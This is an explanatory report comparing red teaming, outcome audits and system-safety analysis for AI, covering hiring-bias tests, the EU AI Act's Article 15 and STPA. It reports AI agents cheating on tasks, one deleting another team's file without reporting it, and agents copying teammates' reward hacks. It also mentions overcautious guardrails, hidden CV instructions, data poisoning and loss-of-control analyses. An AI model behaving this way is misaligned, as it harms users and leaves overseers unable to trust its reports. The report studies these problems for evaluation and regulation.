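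NIST (2025) tested the applications in three ways. An engineer ran a fixed script of prompts, red teamers were told to "break" the guardrails, and ordinary users tried to complete the task. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red teaming was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) scores three of the applications from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is inaccurate or unreliable. The scores combine feedback from 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users with experts' ratings of 196 sessions.

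| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst on a different test, so none of the three tests could have replaced the other two. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, who found it unhelpful and incomplete. One possible reason is an overcautious guardrail, since an application can avoid spoilers by saying very little.

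The script produced the worst result for the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the experts caught, or that the script did not resemble real use. The script contained only eight prompts. The experts also rated the ordinary users' sessions as riskier (3.56) than the users did (2.03), which fits the idea that people overlook errors in a tool that seems helpful.

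The tests were small and used different questionnaires, so the scores are rough. NIST planned for field testing, its name for the test with ordinary users, to show ["whether, how often, and for whom"] an application does harm, but nineteen people are too few to show how often. If each tried an application once, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them would encounter a failure that affects one user in seven. Experts also had difficulty judging the results, answering "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements on whether a guardrail had failed.

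A follow-up exercise at a security conference in October 2024 found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the government never published the results. The red teaming succeeded in finding flaws, but other companies and the public could not learn from them.

### Counting outcomes when nobody attacks

Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting used a grant from Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge to run the clearest test of hiring bias, which looks very little like an attack. According to DSIT, the team used a language model to write eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, then gave them names that suggested different ethnic groups and genders. Nine models each ranked the eight CVs 200 times per job, producing 7,200 rankings in all.

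The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction changed with the job. One model favoured Black candidates and tended to prefer women for a post in human resources, while for one in software engineering it favoured Asian candidates and tended to prefer men. An auditor who averaged the results across jobs might have seen these preferences cancel out and called the model fair.

These preferences show up only over repeated rankings, because eight identical CVs have to come in some order. If half the names were women's, an unbiased model would put a woman first in about 100 of 200 rankings, and rarely in fewer than 86 or more than 114. Two hundred rankings are therefore enough to detect strong preferences, but too few to detect a gap of two or three percentage points. The study also tested language models directly, whereas DSIT notes that many commercial screening tools are closed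 to this kind of scrutiny.

Repeated testing can also reveal unreliability that a single try misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

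If a model got 97% of answers right and its errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. A tester who tries one wording a hundred times may therefore see no failures, even though a slightly different wording would often fail.

Nobody was trying to trick the models, but Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models had already got wrong, so the questions were not a random sample of everyday requests. The 86% therefore shows that even the best models have weak spots on easy tasks, but it doesn't measure how often an employer would encounter one. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

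### Cheating by agents that nobody attacked

Gray Swan also measures misaligned behaviour, which suggests that a security company can look beyond attackers. Its benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

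OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A customer choosing between these models would learn more from these rates than from the contest's break rates, because the customer's agents will mostly do ordinary work. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so a model could cheat more or less often in a particular company.

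Britain's AI Security Institute took a similar approach for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using a language model to read full records of other models' reasoning and actions and flag any cheating. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Since that model may miss some cases, the institute treats its figures as minimums.

Testing agents one at a time can give false reassurance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents which rarely cheated alone often did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

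This experiment measures a harm that arises partly from interaction between agents, so measurement can detect some of the harms that tests of single models miss. The method works because a researcher can build a network of 256 agents and run it again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a labour market.

According to *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in real use, including 622 of destructive actions. The reports are realistic because they come from people who were just trying to get work done, but they are unverified and, like the incident databases, cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

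### Is red teaming mistaken for a full assessment?

Critics accept that red teaming finds real problems but object to how companies and governments use it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues surveyed industry exercises and research and found no agreement on what "red teaming" means. They argue that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection with little behind it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, and that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed.

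After a month of attacks on its safeguards, a hiring vendor could honestly say that its tool had been red-teamed. An employer might then assume that the tool was fair, although nobody had compared its results for men and women. To interpret the vendor's claim, the employer would need to know who the testers imitated and how many ordinary cases they examined. Feffer and Sinha list questions to help organisations plan red-teaming exercises and combine them with other evaluations.

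One reply is to widen what red teams examine. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current practice focuses on flaws in models and neglects the people and organisations around them. It proposes red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI and whom the system might hurt. For the hiring tool, the team might point out that the vendor plans to train it on ten years of decisions by managers who mostly hired men.

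That warning would be valuable and could come before the vendor had built anything, but it would remain a suspicion until somebody checked it by counting. Stretching the term this far would also let a company say it had red teamed a product after either a planning meeting or a month of attacks. The paper calls red teaming only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security need. It also says that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies, so wider red teaming would not by itself oblige anyone to fix what it finds.

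Kennedy and colleagues would instead widen the pool of testers. They argue that AI developers employ most of the people able to run large exercises, while companies that build products on the developers' models may trust that those models are safe. They want public bodies to recruit testers from the general population. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped run such an exercise on cultural bias, covering nine countries and languages. They also argue that outside testing should be part of a developer's wider evaluation, citing among other works *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

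People from nine countries are likely to recognise insults and stereotypes that a team in California would miss. The Singapore exercise also produced material for new benchmarks. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because people can discover a type of failure and repeated tests can then measure it. But volunteers are looking for failures and are not a random sample of users, so adding more of them does not show how often those failures occur.

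### Which harms each method can reach

Red teaming works best when one example is enough to show that something is wrong. Finding harms that consist of a difference in rates requires an audit of outcomes, and finding harms that depend on how people use a system requires a field study. All three methods miss some harms, at least with the data that employers and vendors normally hold.

| Failure | What red teamers can show | What needs an audit or field study | What usually escapes both |
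|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | An openly stereotyped answer | A gap in selection rates | A gap affecting a group that nobody records |
| Unreliability | A wrong answer that someone can check | How often real users get wrong answers | Good applicants whom the tool rejected |
| Misaligned objectives | A situation in which an agent cheats | The share of ordinary runs with cheating | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
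| Structural harm | A plausible scenario | The same people failing everywhere, if someone links employers' records | Slow changes that affect everyone at once |

The hiring tool's mistakes are hardest to detect among the applicants it rejects. An employer can check whether the people it hired do well, but it never sees how the others would have done. The tool could turn away hundreds of excellent candidates while every available measure of its accuracy looked good. The employer could find out by hiring some low-scoring applicants at random and tracking their performance, but few employers would pay for that experiment, and a red team couldn't run it.

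## What does the EU gain by requiring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment tools, to be accurate, robust and secure, and one company is responsible for all three. If a hiring tool ranks good applicants last, its vendor will have to answer for that whether or not anyone tampered with it. But the duty does not apply until December 2027, and different groups are writing the technical standards for it.

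### The company that has to comply

The Act calls this company the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of the job-ranking tool is normally the vendor. The employer is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the vendor's instructions and assigning trained people to oversee the tool. An employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking CVs.

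National authorities can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market, and can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provider therefore has a duty to look for failures, must answer to these authorities, and can usually fix the failures.

When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, it accepted that companies already have to make products that work. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), it still made accuracy and robustness legal requirements to make substandard companies improve. The case for legal requirements is stronger in hiring, because rejected applicants cannot switch to a competing product.

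### What the five paragraphs require

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the full text, which has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Requirement | In the job-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | The tool must still work well two years after an employer buys it |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage ways to measure accuracy and robustness | Vendors may get a common test for ranking CVs |
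| 3 | The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which measures the provider used | An employer can compare tools before buying one |
| 4 | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and systems that keep learning must control feedback loops | An unusual CV format should not ruin an applicant's score |
| 5 | The system must resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance | Hidden instructions in a CV should not work |

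Paragraph 5 also lists attacks that a provider must address where appropriate. They include tampering with training data (data poisoning) or ready-made components (model poisoning), designing inputs to cause a mistake (evasion), and extracting confidential information.

Three failures of the hiring tool show how the paragraphs divide the work:

- **A random error.** The tool occasionally scores a CV as if it were blank. This falls under the first part of paragraph 4. The vendor could add a fail-safe that sends unreadable CVs to a recruiter.
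- **A feedback loop.** The vendor retrains the tool after each hiring round on the people employers chose, and employers choose only from the tool's shortlists. Suppose people with career breaks start as 40% of the shortlist, and each retraining cuts their share by a tenth. After five rounds it is down to 24% (40 × 0.9⁵). The last part of paragraph 4 covers this.
- **A poisoned dataset.** A saboteur alters the records of past hiring decisions so that the tool marks down people with career breaks. Paragraph 5 covers this.

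The feedback loop and the saboteur could produce the same rankings, and Article 15 requires the vendor to deal with both. The main gain from combining the requirements is that the vendor cannot escape responsibility by blaming one cause or the other, even if nobody finds out whether the records were poisoned.

The feedback rule explicitly covers only systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Nolte and colleagues point out that a fixed model can also change the data it later receives. For example, people with career breaks may stop applying to employers that use the tool. They argue that a provider may still have to address this shift under paragraph 1, because it can reduce the model's accuracy over time.

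### Where discrimination comes in

Article 15 mentions bias only in the rule on feedback loops. If a model that doesn't keep learning after release scores women lower from its first day, the vendor's duty to address it comes mainly from two other articles.

Article 10 requires the provider to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. The remaining risk must be acceptable but does not have to be zero. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm (*Lost in Vagueness*, 2025), so a harm counts whether or not there is an attacker.

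The accuracy rules can also help expose discrimination. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the Act's documentation requirements that providers should measure accuracy both overall and separately for the groups on whom they intend the system to be used. Separate measurements could show that a tool is wrong more often about women, unless the past decisions used to judge its accuracy were themselves biased.

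Checking for racial bias often requires data on race, which EU data protection law tightly restricts. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended this permission to deployers, on the grounds that their actions can also cause bias. An employer may therefore check its own results for racial bias when this is strictly necessary, though the permission does not oblige it to.

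Some deployers will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template. The duty covers public bodies and certain private companies, such as those providing public services, but not most private employers.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

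The Act does not define accuracy or robustness, or set a minimum level for either. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look better or worse depending on which measure its provider chooses.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would be good at a job. A useless tool that rejects everyone is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate. A better tool shortlists 100 people, including 40 of the 50 good ones. It makes 70 mistakes (60 people wrongly shortlisted and 10 wrongly rejected), so it is only 93% accurate. Another common measure, the F1 score, puts them in the right order. It combines the share of shortlisted people who are good (40%) with the share of good people who are shortlisted (80%):

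F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53

The useless tool scores zero on this measure because it finds nobody.

Researchers often measure robustness by how far a model's accuracy falls when they disturb its inputs:

Loss of accuracy = accuracy on ordinary CVs − accuracy on altered CVs

A tool that rejects everyone appears perfectly robust because it is 95% accurate on both sets. It also satisfies one reading of the requirement to perform "consistently". Nolte and colleagues suggest that a provider could measure consistency by how much a system's performance varies over time, and this tool's performance does not vary because it makes the same mistakes every month.

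These figures also depend on the vendor knowing which rejected applicants would have been good at the job. It usually doesn't, so the accuracy in the instructions may describe how well the tool predicts recruiters' choices. Paragraph 3 gives employers a number to compare, but they need to know what that number measures.

The terms leave providers with a lot to decide. For example, the Act alone does not give a numerical threshold for an appropriate level of robustness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance checklist, with questions about what that threshold is and whether the provider has checked for EU-approved benchmarks.

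The wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks, which reverses the usual priority in AI security. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks by outsiders. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over what attackers do.

### Where does an error end and an attack begin?

The EU originally treated resilience to attack as part of robustness, an approach Nolte and colleagues trace through its 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and a 2020 policy paper. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to separate the two, assigning attacks to cybersecurity and leaving unintentional causes under robustness.

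The AI Act's separation of accidents from attacks conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers both. A system certified under the Cybersecurity Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. To get its certificate, the provider may therefore have done work on accidents that counts only towards the AI Act's paragraph on attacks.

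Readers also disagree about what Article 15 covers. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer working in AI governance, classes it as "core AI Security obligations". In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness as resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards, and it deals with accidental failures separately. A company that reads Article 15 only as a security rule could assign it to the security department and overlook most of paragraph 4.

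Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the AI model replaced with fixed, human-written rules and checking whether the vulnerability would remain. If the hiring tool only counted keywords, an instruction hidden in a CV to rank the candidate first would have no effect, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. A web address that exposed strangers' CVs would still expose them, so it is an ordinary security bug.

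A misaligned model is harder to fit under these requirements. Paragraph 5 concerns interference by an "unauthorised third party", so it does not cover a tool that has learned to pick candidates recruiters like instead of good ones. The Act does define performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so this tool would perform poorly. But the provider states that purpose, and a provider that promised only to find "candidates recruiters will like" could say the tool was achieving it.

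### When the three goals conflict

Making a model harder to fool can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, although researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Security measures can also hurt honest job applicants. A filter that rejects every CV containing hidden text would block some manipulation, but it might also reject a CV with hidden labels for screen-reader users.

The same provider is accountable for both the attack and the unfair rejection, so it has to weigh these effects against each other. Article 9 calls for an "appropriate balance" between the measures a provider takes, and the recruitment checklist includes a question about whether cybersecurity measures affect the other requirements. A security team judged only on how many attacks it stopped would have no reason to check for such effects.

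### The model underneath the tool

The vendor may build its tool on another company's general-purpose model. The Act has separate rules for these models, and Article 55 applies only to those that pose systemic risks. Their developers must evaluate them, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (quoted in the *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024).

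Article 55 has no general requirement for accuracy or for resilience to errors. Its cybersecurity duty protects the model and the computers that hold it, for example against theft, whereas Article 15 protects the finished system from manipulation. If an update to the model made CV rankings erratic, the model's developer would probably not have breached Article 55, because erratic rankings are not a systemic risk. The vendor would have to notice the problem and either correct for it or switch models. The Act does require the developer to tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do.

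Supervision is also divided. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, so two similar hiring tools could have different supervisors.

### A shortcut for cybersecurity

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products. A high-risk AI system that meets them also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the provider's declaration of conformity covers the latter. The Digital Omnibus copies this rule into the AI Act so that companies are more likely to notice it.

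The rule saves a vendor from proving its cybersecurity twice, but the vendor must still show that its scores are accurate and its tool handles errors well. The rule also helps some vendors more than others, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers software that employers install but usually not a service that they use entirely through a web browser. The first European standard supporting that act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

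### The delay

Article 15 was due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 nine days before that date, postponed it to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place.

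In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not change those demands.

The delay also gives vendors longer to use an exemption. A system lawfully on the market before the start date does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Selling one unit in time exempts other units of the same type and model. A vendor that launched its hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to new employers.

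This could discourage improvements. If the vendor later found that the tool scored women lower, redesigning it to remove the bias might trigger all the high-risk duties at once. Most vendors change their models often, so few tools are likely to stay exempt for long, and employers would still have to obey discrimination law in the meantime.

### Who is writing the standards?

European standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the parts of the Act that standard covers. These standards will therefore strongly influence what "appropriate" means. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

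Two working groups of the same technical committee on AI are writing the standards for these requirements. Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity, while Working Group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", handles accuracy and robustness. Accuracy and robustness once shared a document, but *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing by Germany's standards institute, DIN, now has a separate part for accuracy. DIN also lists a separate part for robustness. It gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects, two days after the requirements were originally due to apply.

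| Failure in the hiring tool | Main rule | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rankings in general | Article 15, paragraphs 1 and 3 | Accuracy | Project began in August |
| Random errors and feedback loops | Article 15, paragraph 4 | Robustness | Project began in August |
| Poisoned data and hidden instructions | Article 15, paragraph 5 | Cybersecurity | Draft open for comment since May |
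| Discrimination | Articles 9 and 10 | Risk management, bias and datasets | Three separate standards in development |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the three standards relevant to discrimination. The committee has finished one important standard, which covers companies' quality management systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

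The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows how narrow a single specialism can be. It covers "exclusively AI-specific cybersecurity aspects" and leaves data governance, human oversight and fundamental rights to other standards. It sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each main kind of attack. It recognises that attacks can harm people's safety, health or rights, but a note to its definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". A vendor that relied on that note could give too little weight to the harm done to rejected applicants.

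The draft is designed to feed its findings into the provider's overall risk management, so someone is expected to combine the results. The document that explains how the standards fit together will give them limited help. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes that document as purely informative, without guidance or requirements.

Outsiders also have difficulty following the development of AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

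### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The EU defines a serious incident by its outcome, whether or not there was an attacker. The definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. This is much broader than the definition in California's SB 53. An employer that discovers a serious incident must tell the vendor.

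But a company cannot report discrimination that nobody has measured. Rejecting good applicants at random would not normally count as a serious incident, because the law gives applicants no general right to an accurate assessment. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but it did postpone the definition of a high-risk system, on which that duty depends. Vendors of hiring tools are therefore unlikely to have to report before December 2027.

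Uuk reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most advanced models, under the Act. It asked how many incidents they have had, how these affected the EU, and what they have since changed. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from campaign groups that want officials to be able to verify such answers, because the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

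### One owner, several specialisms

Article 15 makes one party legally responsible for a hiring tool's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but several kinds of specialist will do the work. Dividing the work is reasonable, since someone who can trace poisoned data may know little about measuring accuracy. The danger is that cybersecurity will get most of the attention, because vendors already have a detailed draft standard for it and may be able to reuse work done to comply with another law. Work on the standards for accuracy and robustness has barely begun.

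Article 17 offers some protection because it requires providers to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and the finished standard on quality management supports this requirement. The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models is more explicit. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign "risk ownership" to particular people and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A vendor of hiring software could likewise put one manager in charge of accuracy, bias and security.

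Checks from outside the company are weaker. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, because only biometric systems, among the high-risk uses the Act lists, can require an outside assessor. An equality regulator has to request the vendor's documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, although it keeps any powers it has under other laws. Applicants can complain to that authority too, but the EU's product liability rules do not compensate them for discrimination or lost wages. So if a tool is simply inaccurate, it is mostly up to the authorities to act.

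Article 15 also applies to each system separately, so a vendor may comply with every paragraph even if its tool rejects the same person at every employer that uses it.

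## Can security analysis start from losses instead of attackers, and what would that cost?

Article 15 makes one company answer for both errors and attacks, but the company's specialists may still look for them separately. A method from safety engineering lets them start together by agreeing on what must not happen. They ask only at the end whether an attacker, an accident or the system's normal operation could cause it. The method can find failures that a threat model leaves out, but it takes a lot of work, and it covers discrimination only if someone lists it as something to prevent.

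### Working backwards from a loss

Older safety methods treat an accident as a chain of component failures, each causing the next. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Leveson (2026) argues that this no longer describes many accidents, because software doesn't wear out. It usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that is unsafe. Leveson therefore treats safety as keeping a system within limits, whether or not anything has broken.

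Her method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended it to security as STPA-Sec. It has four steps:

1. **List the losses.** A loss is damage to something people value, such as a life, privacy or fair treatment. (It has nothing to do with the loss that engineers minimise when they train a model.) The analysts also list hazards, the conditions that could lead to each loss.
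2. **Draw who controls what.** The diagram includes people, software and organisations, the instructions each one gives, and the information that comes back.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An instruction can be unsafe because someone gives it when they shouldn't, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Find the causes.** These include missing information, wrong assumptions and broken equipment. STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks at this step.

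Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges, illustrates why the analysis can leave the attacker until step four. The control system received a false reading that the centrifuges were spinning too slowly, so it sped them up when they were already at full speed. A broken sensor could have led to the same command. An independent speed limit would have protected the centrifuges in either case.

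In March 2025 the engineering standards body SAE published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), so engineers no longer have to piece the method together from research papers. Organisations can also use the standard to meet security requirements.

### Why bring it to AI?

Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can make an AI system safe by working on the model alone. Suppose engineers remove the bias from a model that predicts crime. Police may still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests then become training data for the next model.

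Dobbe's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe says that anyone controlling a process needs the power to act, information about what is happening, an understanding of what their actions will do, and a goal that includes safety limits. The Dutch system had the power to affect families, but it used illegitimate inputs, lacked adequate safeguards and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. If its designers had listed that damage as a loss, they would have had a reason to require a proper way to challenge an accusation.

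Khlaaf, who would place threat models inside a wider safety assessment, adds that the assessment has to be for a particular use. Makers of self-driving cars already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wants similar limits for other AI systems, specifying who uses them, whom they affect and which protected groups they might harm. A hospital can assess a general-purpose model for use on one ward, even though the model's developer cannot assess it for every conceivable use.

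Analysts can list the right loss and still miss its cause. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses an American model that selected patients for extra care, using their past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not realise that their choice of measure had introduced it.

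### A cardiac-arrest warning on a hospital ward

King's College London used a grant from Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge to study Foresight, a model in a pilot to predict cardiac arrest among hospital patients. According to DSIT, the team analysed the model's performance on more than 10,000 patient records and found three problems:

- It did worse for patients with short records, including younger people with few other illnesses and people admitted as emergencies.
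- It relied too much on coded entries, such as diagnoses and procedures, and too little on measurements such as laboratory values and vital signs.
- Its training data under-represented women, because of past disparities in how hospitals identified cardiac arrest.

All of these problems can occur without an attacker or a broken part. An analyst using STPA-Sec could start with four losses: a patient dies because help came too late, some groups of patients get less protection than others, private records leak, and false alarms take staff away from people who need them. One hazard that can lead to the first two is a patient getting worse while nobody on the ward has a reason to check.

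The analyst would then draw the controls. The developer decides how the model works, and hospital managers decide where to use it. The model sends warnings to nurses and doctors, who treat the patient. Measurements, notes and records of past arrests provide the information that comes back. The warning can go wrong in each of the four ways from step three:

| Unsafe control action | On the ward |
|---|---|
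| No warning when staff need one | A newly admitted patient deteriorates and nobody hears about it |
| A warning when staff don't need one | Repeated alarms about stable patients teach staff to ignore them |
| A warning at the wrong time | It arrives too late for treatment to help |
| A warning that stops too soon | Monitoring ends when the patient moves to another ward |

The last step is to ask what could cause each of these. For the missing warning, the answers might look like this:

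| Possible cause | Type | Rule that would help | Suggested owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's record is too short | Normal operation | The tool reports that it lacks data, and staff check the patient themselves | Hospital's clinical safety lead |
| Blood results look dangerous, but the coded diagnoses don't | Normal operation | The model must give enough weight to measurements | Developer's head of product |
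| Past records missed arrests among women | Normal operation | The developer must test the model separately for women | Developer's head of product |
| A nurse enters readings in the wrong record | Accident | The software confirms the patient's identity | Ward manager |
| Ransomware shuts down the records system | Attack | Staff switch to manual checks, and the hospital keeps backups | Hospital's head of security |
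| An insider alters a patient's readings | Attack | The system restricts and logs changes | Hospital's head of security |

Everyone named in the last column needs a duty, the power to carry it out, and someone to answer to. For short records, the hospital would have to make its clinical safety lead responsible for checking how the tool performs on new patients, let the lead stop staff from relying on it for those patients, and hold the lead accountable to a board if nobody checks. The developer would still have to improve the model, so the hospital's contract should say who at the developer must respond.

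Under the first rule, the tool reports when it lacks data, so staff can respond whether the patient has just arrived, a connection has failed or an attacker has deleted the record. The rule would not help against an insider who replaced real readings with plausible false ones, so the analysis still needs people who understand attackers.

### What a threat model would have listed

A security team writing a threat model of the same tool would probably have listed stolen records, ransomware, altered readings, poisoned training data and theft of the model. Those are serious dangers, and the doctors might have missed some of them. But the list would have included none of the three problems that King's College found, even though a short record can leave a patient without a warning, just as a ransomware attack can.

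An overall accuracy figure could also have hidden the problem. Suppose the tool catches 90% of arrests among patients with long records but only 40% among those with short ones. If one arrest in five involves a short record, the tool catches 80% overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). STPA gives an analyst a reason to ask about new patients, but answering the question requires counting outcomes. Filling in the table of causes is also much easier after King's College has found them. An analyst working before the study might have thought of short records and missed the neglected laboratory values.

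The team redesigned the model to perform consistently on long and short records, and built in clinical guidelines to counter the bias in the training data. Clinicians then agreed with the improved model's output in about 90% of test cases. This agreement is encouraging, but doctors who overlook danger signs in women would also agree with a model that misses the same signs.

### Results so far

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a sepsis warning for premature babies in the Netherlands, a program in Canada that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the method needed some adaptation for AI but could uncover hazards that build up from several unrelated problems. It also let them trace a harm back to people who could reduce it, which is a large part of identifying an owner. Their evidence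 is their own experience with three cases, so it gives more support to the claim that the method can work than to the claim that it works better than other methods.

Most of the other recent applications concern advanced models that escape human control:

- Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published plan for controlling an untrustworthy AI and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss.
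- *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that several AI systems can each operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard together.
- *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns one hazard into a rule: if a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, its operators must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

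The method takes time. For the insulin system, Rismani and colleagues' lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. Analysing the image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and Shelby (2022) interviewed 30 people in industry. They found that STPA and an older safety method could give useful structure to work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of AI development.

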